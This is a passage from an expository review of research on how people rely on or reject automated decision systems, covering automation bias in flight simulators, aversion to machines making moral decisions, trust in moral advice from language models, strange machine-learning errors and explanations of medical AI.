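Operators can also rely too much on an automated system. Airlines installed flight computers largely to reduce human error, but Skitka argues in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that such aids create new kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a pilot doesn't notice that the plane has drifted off its altitude because no alarm sounded. A commission error is following an automated instruction even though other available information contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on the computer's advice.

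### Flying with and without the aid

In Skitka's main experiment, which she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map, and another whenever a gauge entered a red zone. If three gauges went red together, they had to press a reset button instead.

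Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events on the screen and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The eight flights lasted about eight minutes each and included 100 events in total. The aid prompted students correctly on 88, gave no prompt on six and a wrong instruction on six.

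| What the aid did | Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 in the third row is the published total minus the other two rows. Students without the aid received no instructions from it, so they could not make a commission error, but they evidently had little trouble with those six events.

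The trade magazine Aviation Today gives the published results as rates. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. (The NASA report at one point puts aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 percent, but its own averages give 59 percent.)

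The aid still did more good than harm, because it was usually right. It raised the share of events that students handled correctly by about 13 percentage points where it worked and lowered it by about 52 points where it failed. At those rates, an aid that failed on more than about one event in five would have been worse than no aid. That threshold would be higher if students checked a less reliable aid more often, and lower if the aid failed on the most dangerous events.

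### Professional pilots

Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false engine fire message. Researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

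*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani in which 75 percent of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist told them to. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake, so some pilots were prone to it even without automation.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), studied pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer screens have replaced most of the dials. When these pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Pilots' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of whether they checked, since a pilot could sincerely report having confirmed a fire on instruments that showed nothing unusual. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots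 in the 1998 study were more susceptible to omission errors.

### Accountability, training and a second pair of eyes

Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in the 1998 study. But Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable, both for their performance and for how they worked with the automation, were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. They made this comparison after the fact, so it may only show that careful pilots feel accountable and also check more. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a later experiment by Skitka's team in which accountability reduced both kinds of error, but only when participants had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Answering for the joystick task alone did not help.

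Skitka also tested whether a second person would catch the errors. She had 144 students use the simulator, either alone or in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot helped monitor the screen while working through multiplication problems. Pairs did no better than students working alone. The multiplication may have left co-pilots too busy to help much, but Skitka reports that the bias also persisted in a parallel study of two-person crews of real pilots.

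The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students who learned that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Students who learned that they *must* check followed 3.31, but the improvement was not reliable. Students who also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no detectable effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because people have nothing to verify when the aid gives no instruction.

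### Four explanations

One explanation is that people use the aid as a mental shortcut. Reading gauges takes effort and the aid is usually right, so they follow its prompts instead of checking the gauges themselves. When the aid fails, they have no other information to correct it. Jovchevski and colleagues trace the idea to the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people tend to put as little mental effort as they can into a decision.

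Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more emphasis on attention. Someone doing several tasks at once may shift attention from those the automation covers to the others. On this account, the person has put their effort elsewhere and is not necessarily lazy. Skitka's results offer little support for the idea that this effort went into the joystick task, because students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias when people had only one task, such as interpreting a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Competing tasks are therefore not necessary for the bias, though they may make it worse.

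A third explanation is that people trust the aid more than it deserves. If so, they might follow it even after reading a gauge that contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite works that treat this overtrust as a primary cause of automation bias, including a 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. They also describe an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which most participants initially expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Parasuraman and Manzey combine this explanation with their own, since people who trust a system too much have less reason to watch it.

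People may also hand over responsibility to the computer. Psychologists have found that people often make less effort in a group than alone, and Skitka suggests that people treat the computer as another team member. Among her students, those who felt more strongly that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining behaviour they had already noticed in themselves.

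The students' opinions of the aid are a problem for the overtrust explanation. The aid's instructions were correct 94 percent of the time, but students estimated about 82 percent on average and still followed most of the wrong ones. However, students who believed that the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Distrust may have made these students more careful, or they may have noticed more of the aid's mistakes because they checked the gauges.

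### Did they look at the gauges?

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know whether people who follow a wrong instruction saw the evidence against it. If they did not, they may have taken a shortcut, divided their attention or handed responsibility to the aid. If they saw and understood the evidence but still followed the aid, overtrust becomes a more likely explanation.

Skitka tried to settle this with written scenarios in which nobody had to look for anything. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated a fire in one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. In 18 versions, students read how often the computer and the gauges were right and chose which engine to shut down.

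The average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant also produced averages close to zero. Skitka concludes that commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check the gauges, not from dismissing what they showed. Her evidence makes a general preference for computers unlikely, at least when people know exactly how reliable each source is. It is weaker evidence about a busy pilot, who has only a few seconds to find the conflicting reading and interpret it.

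The scenarios also suggest another possible cause of commission errors. In the nuclear scenario, people tended to side with whichever source called for an emergency shutdown. The average was 0.36 when the computer called for it and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the simulator, the aid always called for some action, while the gauges generally called for a different action or none. Some students may therefore have followed wrong instructions because they preferred doing something to doing nothing. This preference would also help explain why pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, since a needless shutdown might seem less dangerous than an uncontrolled fire. It can't explain omission errors, where people did too little.

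A more direct approach is to record what people look at. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check each diagnosis against other readings. Each reading stayed hidden until a participant clicked on it and then appeared for only ten seconds, so the researchers could tell who had opened the readings needed to check a diagnosis.

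In two earlier studies with a similar system, between 21 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings needed to check it, which supports Skitka's conclusion about checking, but a minority had opened them all and still accepted the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues suggest, based on their own second experiment, that people make commission errors in three ways: they do not check everything, they see the contradictory information and discount it, or they look at it without taking it in.

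A record of clicks doesn't show whether someone discounted a reading or never took it in. Researchers could stop the simulation and ask the person what value a gauge had just shown. Asking whether the person had checked the gauge would be less useful, given the pilots' false memories.

Other experiments could distinguish between the possible reasons people don't check the gauges. If the joystick draws their attention away, errors should fall when researchers remove it. If people are saving effort, errors should continue without the joystick but fall when the gauges are easier to read. The effect of responsibility is harder to isolate. In Skitka's later experiment, people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance, but accountability also gives people a reason to work harder, so the result is also consistent with saving effort.

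### What is wrong with deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues think it matters morally whether people saw the contrary evidence. They call it *weak* automation bias when an operator follows the system without consulting readily accessible evidence, which is negligent. They call it *strong* automation bias when she has attended to that evidence but still defers to the system, treating its judgment as more credible than her own simply because of its source. They exclude mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload, since a warning she has no time to read is not really accessible.

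Evidence cited for strong bias includes a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved their accuracy in 29 cases, but in the other 38, about 7 percent of all cases, they gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one. Klingbeil and colleagues found a larger effect in a game where participants decided whether to cooperate with another player. Among those who thought the other player was very likely to refuse, 6 percent cooperated without advice and 44 percent cooperated when they believed an AI had recommended it. The same recommendation from a human expert had no significant effect.

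Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people's confidence in their own judgment has no bearing on whether their trust in a system is calibrated. They are answering the objection that it may be reasonable for an unsure expert to defer to a system with a better record. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. He knows the scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, but he accepts its high-risk label because the system has usually been right. If the label is wrong, they would call his decision biased.

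The reply works for the loan officer because he has a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. It is less convincing for the pathologists, because the figures show which changes turned out badly but not whether the pathologists had good reason to expect those results. In the invented loan example, the clerk who always followed the machine also made some avoidable mistakes, and if we looked only at those mistakes and called them bias, we would condemn a policy that was sensible overall.

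Jovchevski and colleagues make two moral arguments against strong bias. One is that it can undermine a person's autonomy. They describe a radiologist who sees irregular edges on a lung nodule, knows that the patient has smoked heavily, and judges that the nodule is probably not benign. The system labels it benign, and he discharges the patient against his own judgment because he considers the system more authoritative. They concede that this argument doesn't cover someone who is undecided. But if such a person keeps abandoning correct judgments for wrong advice and never lowers her trust, they argue, she may not be exercising her ability to revise her beliefs. They also blame institutions that demand a long justification from anyone who departs from the system's recommendation, because staff may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

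Their other argument concerns the people the decision affects. When lives are at stake, institutions keep a human involved so that someone will weigh the reasons in the particular case. An operator who says the system is usually reliable gives a reason to trust it but does not address the evidence about the patient in front of her. They even consider a mistake made this way more troubling than the same mistake by a fully autonomous machine.

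This argument is stronger than the one from autonomy because it does not depend on whether the operator's beliefs are consistent. But a patient who wants the right diagnosis may reasonably prefer a doctor who defers to a better system over one who thinks independently and is wrong more often. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system is much more accurate and humans cannot check its work. The case for a duty to exercise judgment is therefore most persuasive where the human knows something the system has missed.

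They suggest two remedies, both meant to make people stop and think. A "reflection machine" prompts the operator with questions, such as whether she has considered another diagnosis. A "rebutting defeater" displays evidence against the system's recommendation next to the recommendation. Skitka's results give more reason for optimism about the defeater, because her students ignored a bare prompt to verify, but people followed the more reliable source when she showed them both sources. A reflection machine's questions require more of people than the word "Verify" does, so they may work better than that prompt did. Both remedies are less promising for strong bias, since a strongly biased operator has already seen the contrary evidence.

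### Why people both reject and follow machines

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people abandoned a model after seeing it err. One difference is that Dietvorst's forecasters got the actual result after every practice forecast, so they could not miss the model's errors, while the students in the simulator could catch the aid's errors only by reading the gauges. People who stop checking a machine don't see the mistakes that would give them a reason to start checking again.

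Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid affected people more than a run of reliable performance did. In the earlier life-support studies, participants who had never experienced a failure were more inclined to accept diagnoses without checking them. An operator could therefore rely on a machine too much for months, then rely on it too little after catching it in a serious mistake.

People in the two sets of experiments also had different amounts to do. The forecasters could consider one applicant at a time. The students had to watch four gauges and a map for more than an hour while steering, and following the aid was the easiest way to cope. The correct information was always on the screen, but checking it still took attention every few seconds. In the written scenarios, where checking took no effort, the preference for the computer disappeared.

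People can also follow a machine without having a high opinion of it. Skitka's students underestimated the aid's reliability by about 12 percentage points, so they might have seemed mildly averse to it in a survey, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Unlike Dietvorst's forecasters, they never had to choose between a machine and a human.

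## Moral decisions by machines: whether the decider seems to have a mind

People in the flight simulator could check the computer against the gauges, but there is no similar check for moral decisions like whether a prisoner deserves parole, or whether a surgeon should risk a child's life to save him from paralysis. Many people don't want a machine to make these decisions, even when they know it decided well. Psychologists have traced part of this reluctance to ontological distance, particularly the belief that machines have no mind.

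### Thinking and feeling

Nobody can observe another mind directly, so people have to judge how much of a mind someone or something has. According to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007), a study in *Science* by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people judge this on two dimensions, not on the single scale from less mind to more that was traditionally assumed. The first is agency, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions. The second is experience, the capacity to feel sensations and emotions such as pain and fear. Either can be high while the other is low, since a chess computer seems able to plan but not to suffer, and a newborn baby the opposite.

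Perceived agency and experience both affect moral judgment. People blame children less than adults because children seem to have less agency, and people who attribute less experience to animals are more likely to eat meat. People therefore seem to rely mostly on agency to judge who can do wrong and on experience to judge who can be wronged. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) suspected that experience also affects whom people accept as a moral decision-maker. A decider that can't feel pain can't share the pain of the people its decision will hurt, and the public may see such empathy as part of judging well.

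### Who may decide about life and death

Bigman and Gray tested this online with Americans and Canadians on Mechanical Turk, usually about 240 per study. In the first six studies, some participants read about a human decider and the rest about a machine. They then rated, from 1 to 5, whether it was appropriate for that decider to make the decision, whether that decider should make it, and whether that decider should be forbidden from making it. Bigman and Gray combined these ratings into a permissibility score.

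In the driving study, participants said who should make life-and-death decisions in a new car model. In the parole study, either a supercomputer called CompNet or a state committee made the decision. The medical studies concerned Jason, a child hit by a car who will probably never walk again. Surgery could repair his spine but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military studies, either Colonel Jones or CompNet orders a missile strike on a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb.

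| Study | Decision | Human's permissibility | Machine's permissibility | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 | −1.60 |
| 2 | Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 | −1.61 |
| 3 | Surgery, Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | −0.79 |
| 4 | Missile kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | −1.17 |
| 4, repeated | The same, with no mention of compassion | 2.77 | 1.65 | −1.03 |
| 5 | Missile strike, good and bad outcomes together | 3.53 | 1.90 | −1.50 |
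| 6 | Surgery, Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | −0.62 |

The values of d, negative where people favoured the human, follow from the published averages and standard deviations. (For Study 4, the paper prints a slightly larger effect, 1.26.)

Even the smallest of these effects is about three times the average aversion of −0.21 that Zehnle and colleagues found across two decades of consumer research. But Bigman and Gray deliberately chose extreme dilemmas, so we can't infer from these effects how people feel about a machine that decides on a parking fine. The studies also included only moral decisions, so they can't show that the aversion is specific to morality.

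People might prefer a human decider because they expect a machine to decide worse. To address this, Bigman and Gray told participants in Studies 3 to 6 how the decision turned out. A good outcome made both deciders more acceptable, but people still preferred the human, even when Jason regained full control of his body. Fear of a bad result in that case therefore can't be the only reason for the preference. Participants may also have doubted the machine's general ability, since someone can read about one successful operation and think that HealthComp got lucky.

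Some of the wording also favoured the humans. Participants in the parole study read that the decision depends partly on the prisoner's remorse and on victims' emotional testimony. They were told that the committee included legal and mental health experts, while CompNet did calculations and made decisions for various government agencies. A preference for the committee could therefore be a preference for relevant expertise. In Studies 3 and 4, participants read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When Bigman and Gray removed this statement from the missile study, the gap only fell from 1.28 points to 1.12.

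### How much the missing mind explains

Participants in Studies 2 to 6 also rated the decider's agency, meaning its ability to do things like plan and communicate, and its experience, meaning its ability to feel things like fear. The machines scored 2.3 to 2.7 out of 5 for agency and 1.1 to 1.3 for experience, close to the lowest possible score. The humans scored 3.1 to 4.4 on both.

Bigman and Gray then used a mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits an effect into the parts that pass through other variables and a remainder:

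gap in permissibility = (a₁ × b₁) + (a₂ × b₂) + c

Here a₁ is how much more agency people see in the human than in the machine, and b₁ is how much permissibility rises with each extra point of perceived agency, holding perceived experience and the type of decider constant. a₂ and b₂ are the same quantities for experience, and c is the part of the permissibility gap that agency and experience leave unexplained. In the parole study, the committee scored 1.15 points higher than the machine on agency, and each extra point of agency went with 0.68 more points of permissibility. Agency therefore accounts for 1.15 × 0.68 = 0.78 points of the gap.

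| Study | Gap | Through agency | Through experience | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, parole | 1.60 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 3, Jason dies | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 |
| 4, missile | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 4, repeated | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 5, missile, both outcomes | 1.62 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 6, Jason recovers | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 | −0.30 |

These figures are twice the published coefficients, which measure half the difference between human and machine. Because of rounding, some rows are off by 0.02. Perceived mind accounts for more than half of the gap in every study, and the remainder differs significantly from zero only in Studies 2 and 5. The part of the gap explained by perceived experience does not differ significantly from zero in Study 6.

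The analysis can't prove that a missing mind causes the aversion. Participants were randomly assigned a decider to read about, but they formed their own views of its mind. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer sending a child into surgery may give it a low rating for its ability to think because of that dislike. This is a particular concern in Studies 3 to 6, where participants rated the decider's acceptability before they rated its mind.

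The experience scores are also a problem because nearly everyone gave the machines the minimum, so a low score mostly shows that the participant had read about a machine. Any other difference between a computer and a colonel, such as whether a court could punish the decider, might look like an effect of experience. This may be why the split between agency and experience varies so much from study to study.

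An extra experiment without machines provides better causal evidence. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 485 people to read descriptions of Colonel Jones as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. High agency raised his permissibility from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. Because the assignment was random, these differences show that a decider's apparent mind affects whether people want it to decide. But each difference is only about half a point, while the gap between the colonel and CompNet in Study 5 was 1.63. Even a colonel described as low in experience presumably seems to feel more than a computer does, so the comparison may understate the importance of mind.

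### More feeling, more skill or less power

If people object to a machine because it can't feel, they should object less to one that seems to feel. In Study 8, 240 people listened to a recording of HealthComp. Some heard a flat computer voice that said it had no emotions, and others heard an expressive voice that said it did. The expressive voice raised the score for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

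Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings unnerved people (the uncanny valley effect), which cancelled out the benefit. A simpler explanation is that the rise in perceived experience was too small to matter much. In Study 3, each point of perceived experience was associated with about 0.26 points of permissibility, so a rise of 0.81 points should produce a gain of about 0.21. The actual gain was 0.14, and the study was too small to distinguish a gain of 0.21 from zero.

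Skill made a large difference only when participants chose between the two deciders. When HealthComp and Dr Jones both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate rose to 95 percent and the doctor's stayed at 75, 72 percent chose it. But participants who read about only one decider did not find a decider with a 95 percent success rate significantly more acceptable than one with 75 percent, although they knew that the average for doctors was 75. They rated the expert machine slightly lower than the average doctor (2.63 compared with 2.94), though this difference was just short of statistical significance. A hospital could therefore get opposite answers from the same patients, depending on whether it asks if they mind a computer deciding or asks them to choose between the computer and a doctor.

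In Study 7, 100 people chose whether HealthComp, Dr Jones, or Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp should make the decision. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor with advice. So most people will let a machine take part in a moral decision if a human has the last word. The cockpit experiments give reason for caution, because the pilots also had the last word and still followed a false fire warning.

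### Patients who feel they are different

People can also object to a machine for reasons that have little to do with whether it can feel. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use healthcare provided by a machine than by a human, and were willing to pay less for it. They attribute this to uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about a patient and treat her as an average case.

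Longoni and colleagues have stronger evidence for this cause than a mediation analysis alone. They found more resistance among people who thought of themselves as more unique. The researchers could also remove the resistance by describing the machine's care as personalised, by having the machine treat somebody other than the participant, or by having it only support a human's decision. Qin and colleagues' pooled results also suggest that people want a human where they want personal treatment.

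Uniqueness neglect can't explain Jason's case, though. Bigman and Gray's participants always judged decisions about other people, and Longoni and colleagues found that the resistance went away in that situation. People's worry about having their uniqueness overlooked therefore seems to be separate from their objection to a mindless decider, and a hospital that dealt with one might still face the other.

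A reanalysis of experiments on resistance to medical AI showed that people preferred a machine when it clearly outperformed the human. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) say they never claimed that people always reject medical AI. They see resistance as one consideration among several, which a better success rate or a lower price can outweigh.

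### Tasks that seem subjective

Another view is that the type of task matters more than the type of decider. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) summarise earlier research as showing that people generally trust algorithms with objective, data-based decisions but hesitate to trust them with subjective decisions, especially moral ones. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) found a similar pattern among 55 students in Colombia, who chose a guide for each of 30 situations. The students mostly chose AI for questions of fact, such as the year someone invented the light bulb, and people for social and moral questions, such as what to do about a wish for revenge. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less chose AI more often.

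The explanation based on subjectivity overlaps with the one about minds, since people may think that subjective questions require feelings. The evidence for it is also mixed. Qin and colleagues found that ratings of how analytical or emotional a decision was did not predict preferences across their pooled experiments. The same task can also seem more or less subjective depending on how someone describes it. For example, a parole board could ask whether a prisoner deserves release or how likely he is to reoffend, and a computer seems much better suited to the second question.

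### Moral advice from language models

Bigman and Gray's participants never saw any reasoning from the machine. Language models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, give reasons in ordinary prose, and readers often like those reasons. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate short moral evaluations without knowing whether a human or GPT-4 had written them. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people tended to rate GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human answers came from undergraduates, and its title suggests that readers were responding to style.

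Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Meincke and colleagues warn that the model's training data may have included some of those columns.

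Meincke and colleagues therefore used 20 columns that appeared after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less. When people saw both pieces of advice without knowing who wrote them, they chose GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. A panel of clergy and academics chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but the panel was too small to distinguish this from an even split.

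The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. People who saw only the dilemmas chose a human adviser 72.6 percent of the time. Those who read both pieces of advice and knew who had written each chose the human's 53.2 percent of the time, and those who read both without knowing who wrote them chose it 46.3 percent of the time. Naming the authors therefore lowered GPT-4's share by about seven points, but the preference for a human was much weaker among people who had read what the machine wrote. This is the reverse of the forecasting experiments, where people who saw the model perform turned against it. The forecasters saw the model miss a known answer, whereas a moral dilemma has no known answer that could reveal a mistake.

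Part of the fall from 72.6 to 53.2 percent may come from the groups answering different questions. The group who saw only the dilemmas said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI. The other groups said which piece of advice was more useful. Someone can find a machine's advice useful and still want to talk to a person.

High ratings also don't show that a model shares people's moral views. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two ChatGPT models' answers on 60 situations with the average judgments of 940 people. The two sets of ratings rose and fell together but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did.

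### Which kind of mind makes people take advice

Nearly all of these results are about what people say, and stated trust is a poor predictor of reliance. Researchers have to watch people use advice to find out whether they act differently when the adviser seems to have a mind.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, studied 410 American adults. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier. Both the advice and the participants' own answers were right about 62 percent of the time. Participants also rated ChatGPT, from 1 to 100, on its capacity for consciousness, on ten abilities related to intelligence,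 such as reasoning and memory, and on ten feelings, such as fear and hope.

On average, they rated its intelligence at 59 and its experience at 12. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern among 529 people. These participants thought ChatGPT could think better than infants and animals but not as well as adults, and could feel less than any of them.

When ChatGPT's advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58 percent of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched much more readily, while those who thought it had more feelings switched slightly less. The correlation between attributing consciousness to ChatGPT and switching was −0.10, and the data were about 50 times more likely under no correlation than under a positive one. Seeing ChatGPT as conscious therefore did not appear to make people more willing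 to follow its advice.

Participants who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT reported more trust in it generally (a correlation of 0.25) but took its advice no more often. A company relying on a survey would have expected a more person-like assistant to have more influence, at least on questions like these.

These results seem to contradict the Colonel Jones experiment, where more capacity for feeling made the decider more acceptable. But people may want a decider with feelings only when the decision calls for sympathy, and comparing the populations of Colombia and Germany does not. Accepting a machine's advice is also different from agreeing that it should have the power to decide. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites healthcare research in which a machine's apparent intelligence influenced whether people would follow its ethical recommendations,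 so intelligence probably matters for moral advice too. The effect of apparent feelings on whether people follow moral advice is less clear.

Colombatto and colleagues measured people's beliefs about ChatGPT without trying to change them, so their correlations have the same weakness as Bigman and Gray's mediation analysis. People who already found ChatGPT useful may both call it intelligent and take its advice. An experiment that changed these beliefs would settle the question, but researchers don't yet have a dependable way to change them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports such a change. Stone, however, found that news stories describing language models in human terms had no more effect than stories describing them as computation.

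The expressive recording made HealthComp seem to feel more without giving it any feelings, and scientists still disagree about whether any current system could be conscious. If people want a judge or surgeon to have real concern for whoever might suffer, a sympathetic voice gives them a reason to accept the machine but doesn't provide that concern.

### Errors that no person would make

Part of the distance between people and algorithms may be real, whatever people believe about machines' minds. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that machine-learning systems can go wrong in ways that healthy humans don't. They call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if it strikes people as wildly wrong once they know the right answer. In one case, researchers altered a photograph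 of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a neural network labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. Unaltered photographs sometimes cause such errors too. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine a medical system that can choose among hundreds of neurological diagnoses and mistakes a brain tumour for meningitis because of some inscrutable pattern in a scan.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that measured reliability is not all that matters. Suppose an oncologist gets 950 of every 1,000 judgments right and a machine gets 990 right, and they disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. If only measured reliability mattered, we should believe the machine. They support their argument with a thought experiment by Paul Humphreys, who has also studied how neural networks fail. A man called Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus.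 Humphreys thinks such a blunder should make us doubt that Roger's other beliefs about cubes were well founded. We can usually judge human experts by counting their errors, because we make similar ones ourselves and know roughly how bad they get, but we have no such background knowledge about a machine.

The argument shows that counting errors alone can mislead, but it doesn't show that measurement is the wrong approach. The oncologist makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the machine makes ten, so the oncologist is safer only if the machine's errors do, on average, more than five times as much harm. A defender of measured reliability can accept this and weigh each error by its consequences.

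Rare errors are harder to rule out by testing. If testers see no disastrous mistakes in 1,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 (at 95 percent confidence), and it could be higher if future patients differ from those in the test. The same arithmetic applies to a doctor's record, but we also know a great deal about how doctors go wrong.

Humphreys has suggested accepting only models whose errors never exceed a fixed size. Rathkopf and Heinrichs find this appealing but point out that testing could never prove that a model meets the condition. The rule would also mean rejecting some accurate models in favour of less accurate ones that make more familiar mistakes. They admit that this is hard to justify where accuracy matters most.

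The argument from strange error is also weaker when a system has few answers to choose from, because a wildly wrong answer requires many possible answers. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a system which only reports whether a disease is present can make such an error. Most of Bigman and Gray's dilemmas were similarly limited to two options, such as whether or not to operate. The drone case is a partial exception, because CompNet had to rely on an image of a man who matched a terrorist's description.

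Strange errors make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Engineers can't foresee a particular strange error, so Rathkopf and Heinrichs don't think they are to blame for it if they tested the system carefully. They would blame engineers who tested carelessly, and hospitals that hid the possibility of such errors from patients. In some cases, a patient is seriously injured and nobody deserves punishment, so Rathkopf and Heinrichs recommend compensation schemes that pay without identifying a culprit.

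## Skin-cancer tests and apartment prices: what explanations change

A patient may want to know how an algorithm decided that her mole was harmless before she accepts the result. Many researchers hope an explanation would make her more willing to use a good system and help her notice when it is wrong. Experiments give fairly good evidence that explanations make people more willing to use a system, but much weaker evidence that they help people catch its mistakes.

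### How well people think they understand a doctor

People may object to an algorithm's hidden workings because they believe they understand how a doctor makes decisions. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) tested this with a method psychologists had earlier used on mechanical devices. People tend to rate their understanding of a device highly, then lower the rating after they try to explain the device step by step and find they can't. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

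A poster with earlier data from the same project (Cadario, 2020) describes the procedure. Participants read about either a doctor or an algorithm that examines skin scans for cancer, and rated how well they understood the process from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). They then wrote down the steps they thought it involved and rated their understanding again. On the most natural reading of the poster's chart, the average fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. Explaining the process reduced people's confidence more for the doctor, but they still rated their understanding of the doctor about 0.7 points higher.

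Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found larger drops in three experiments with about 400 people each. Participants read either about a judge assessing whether a prisoner will reoffend, a recruiter watching video interviews or a radiologist looking for arthritis in scans, or about an algorithm doing the same job. Half rated their understanding straight away, and the other half tried to explain the process first.

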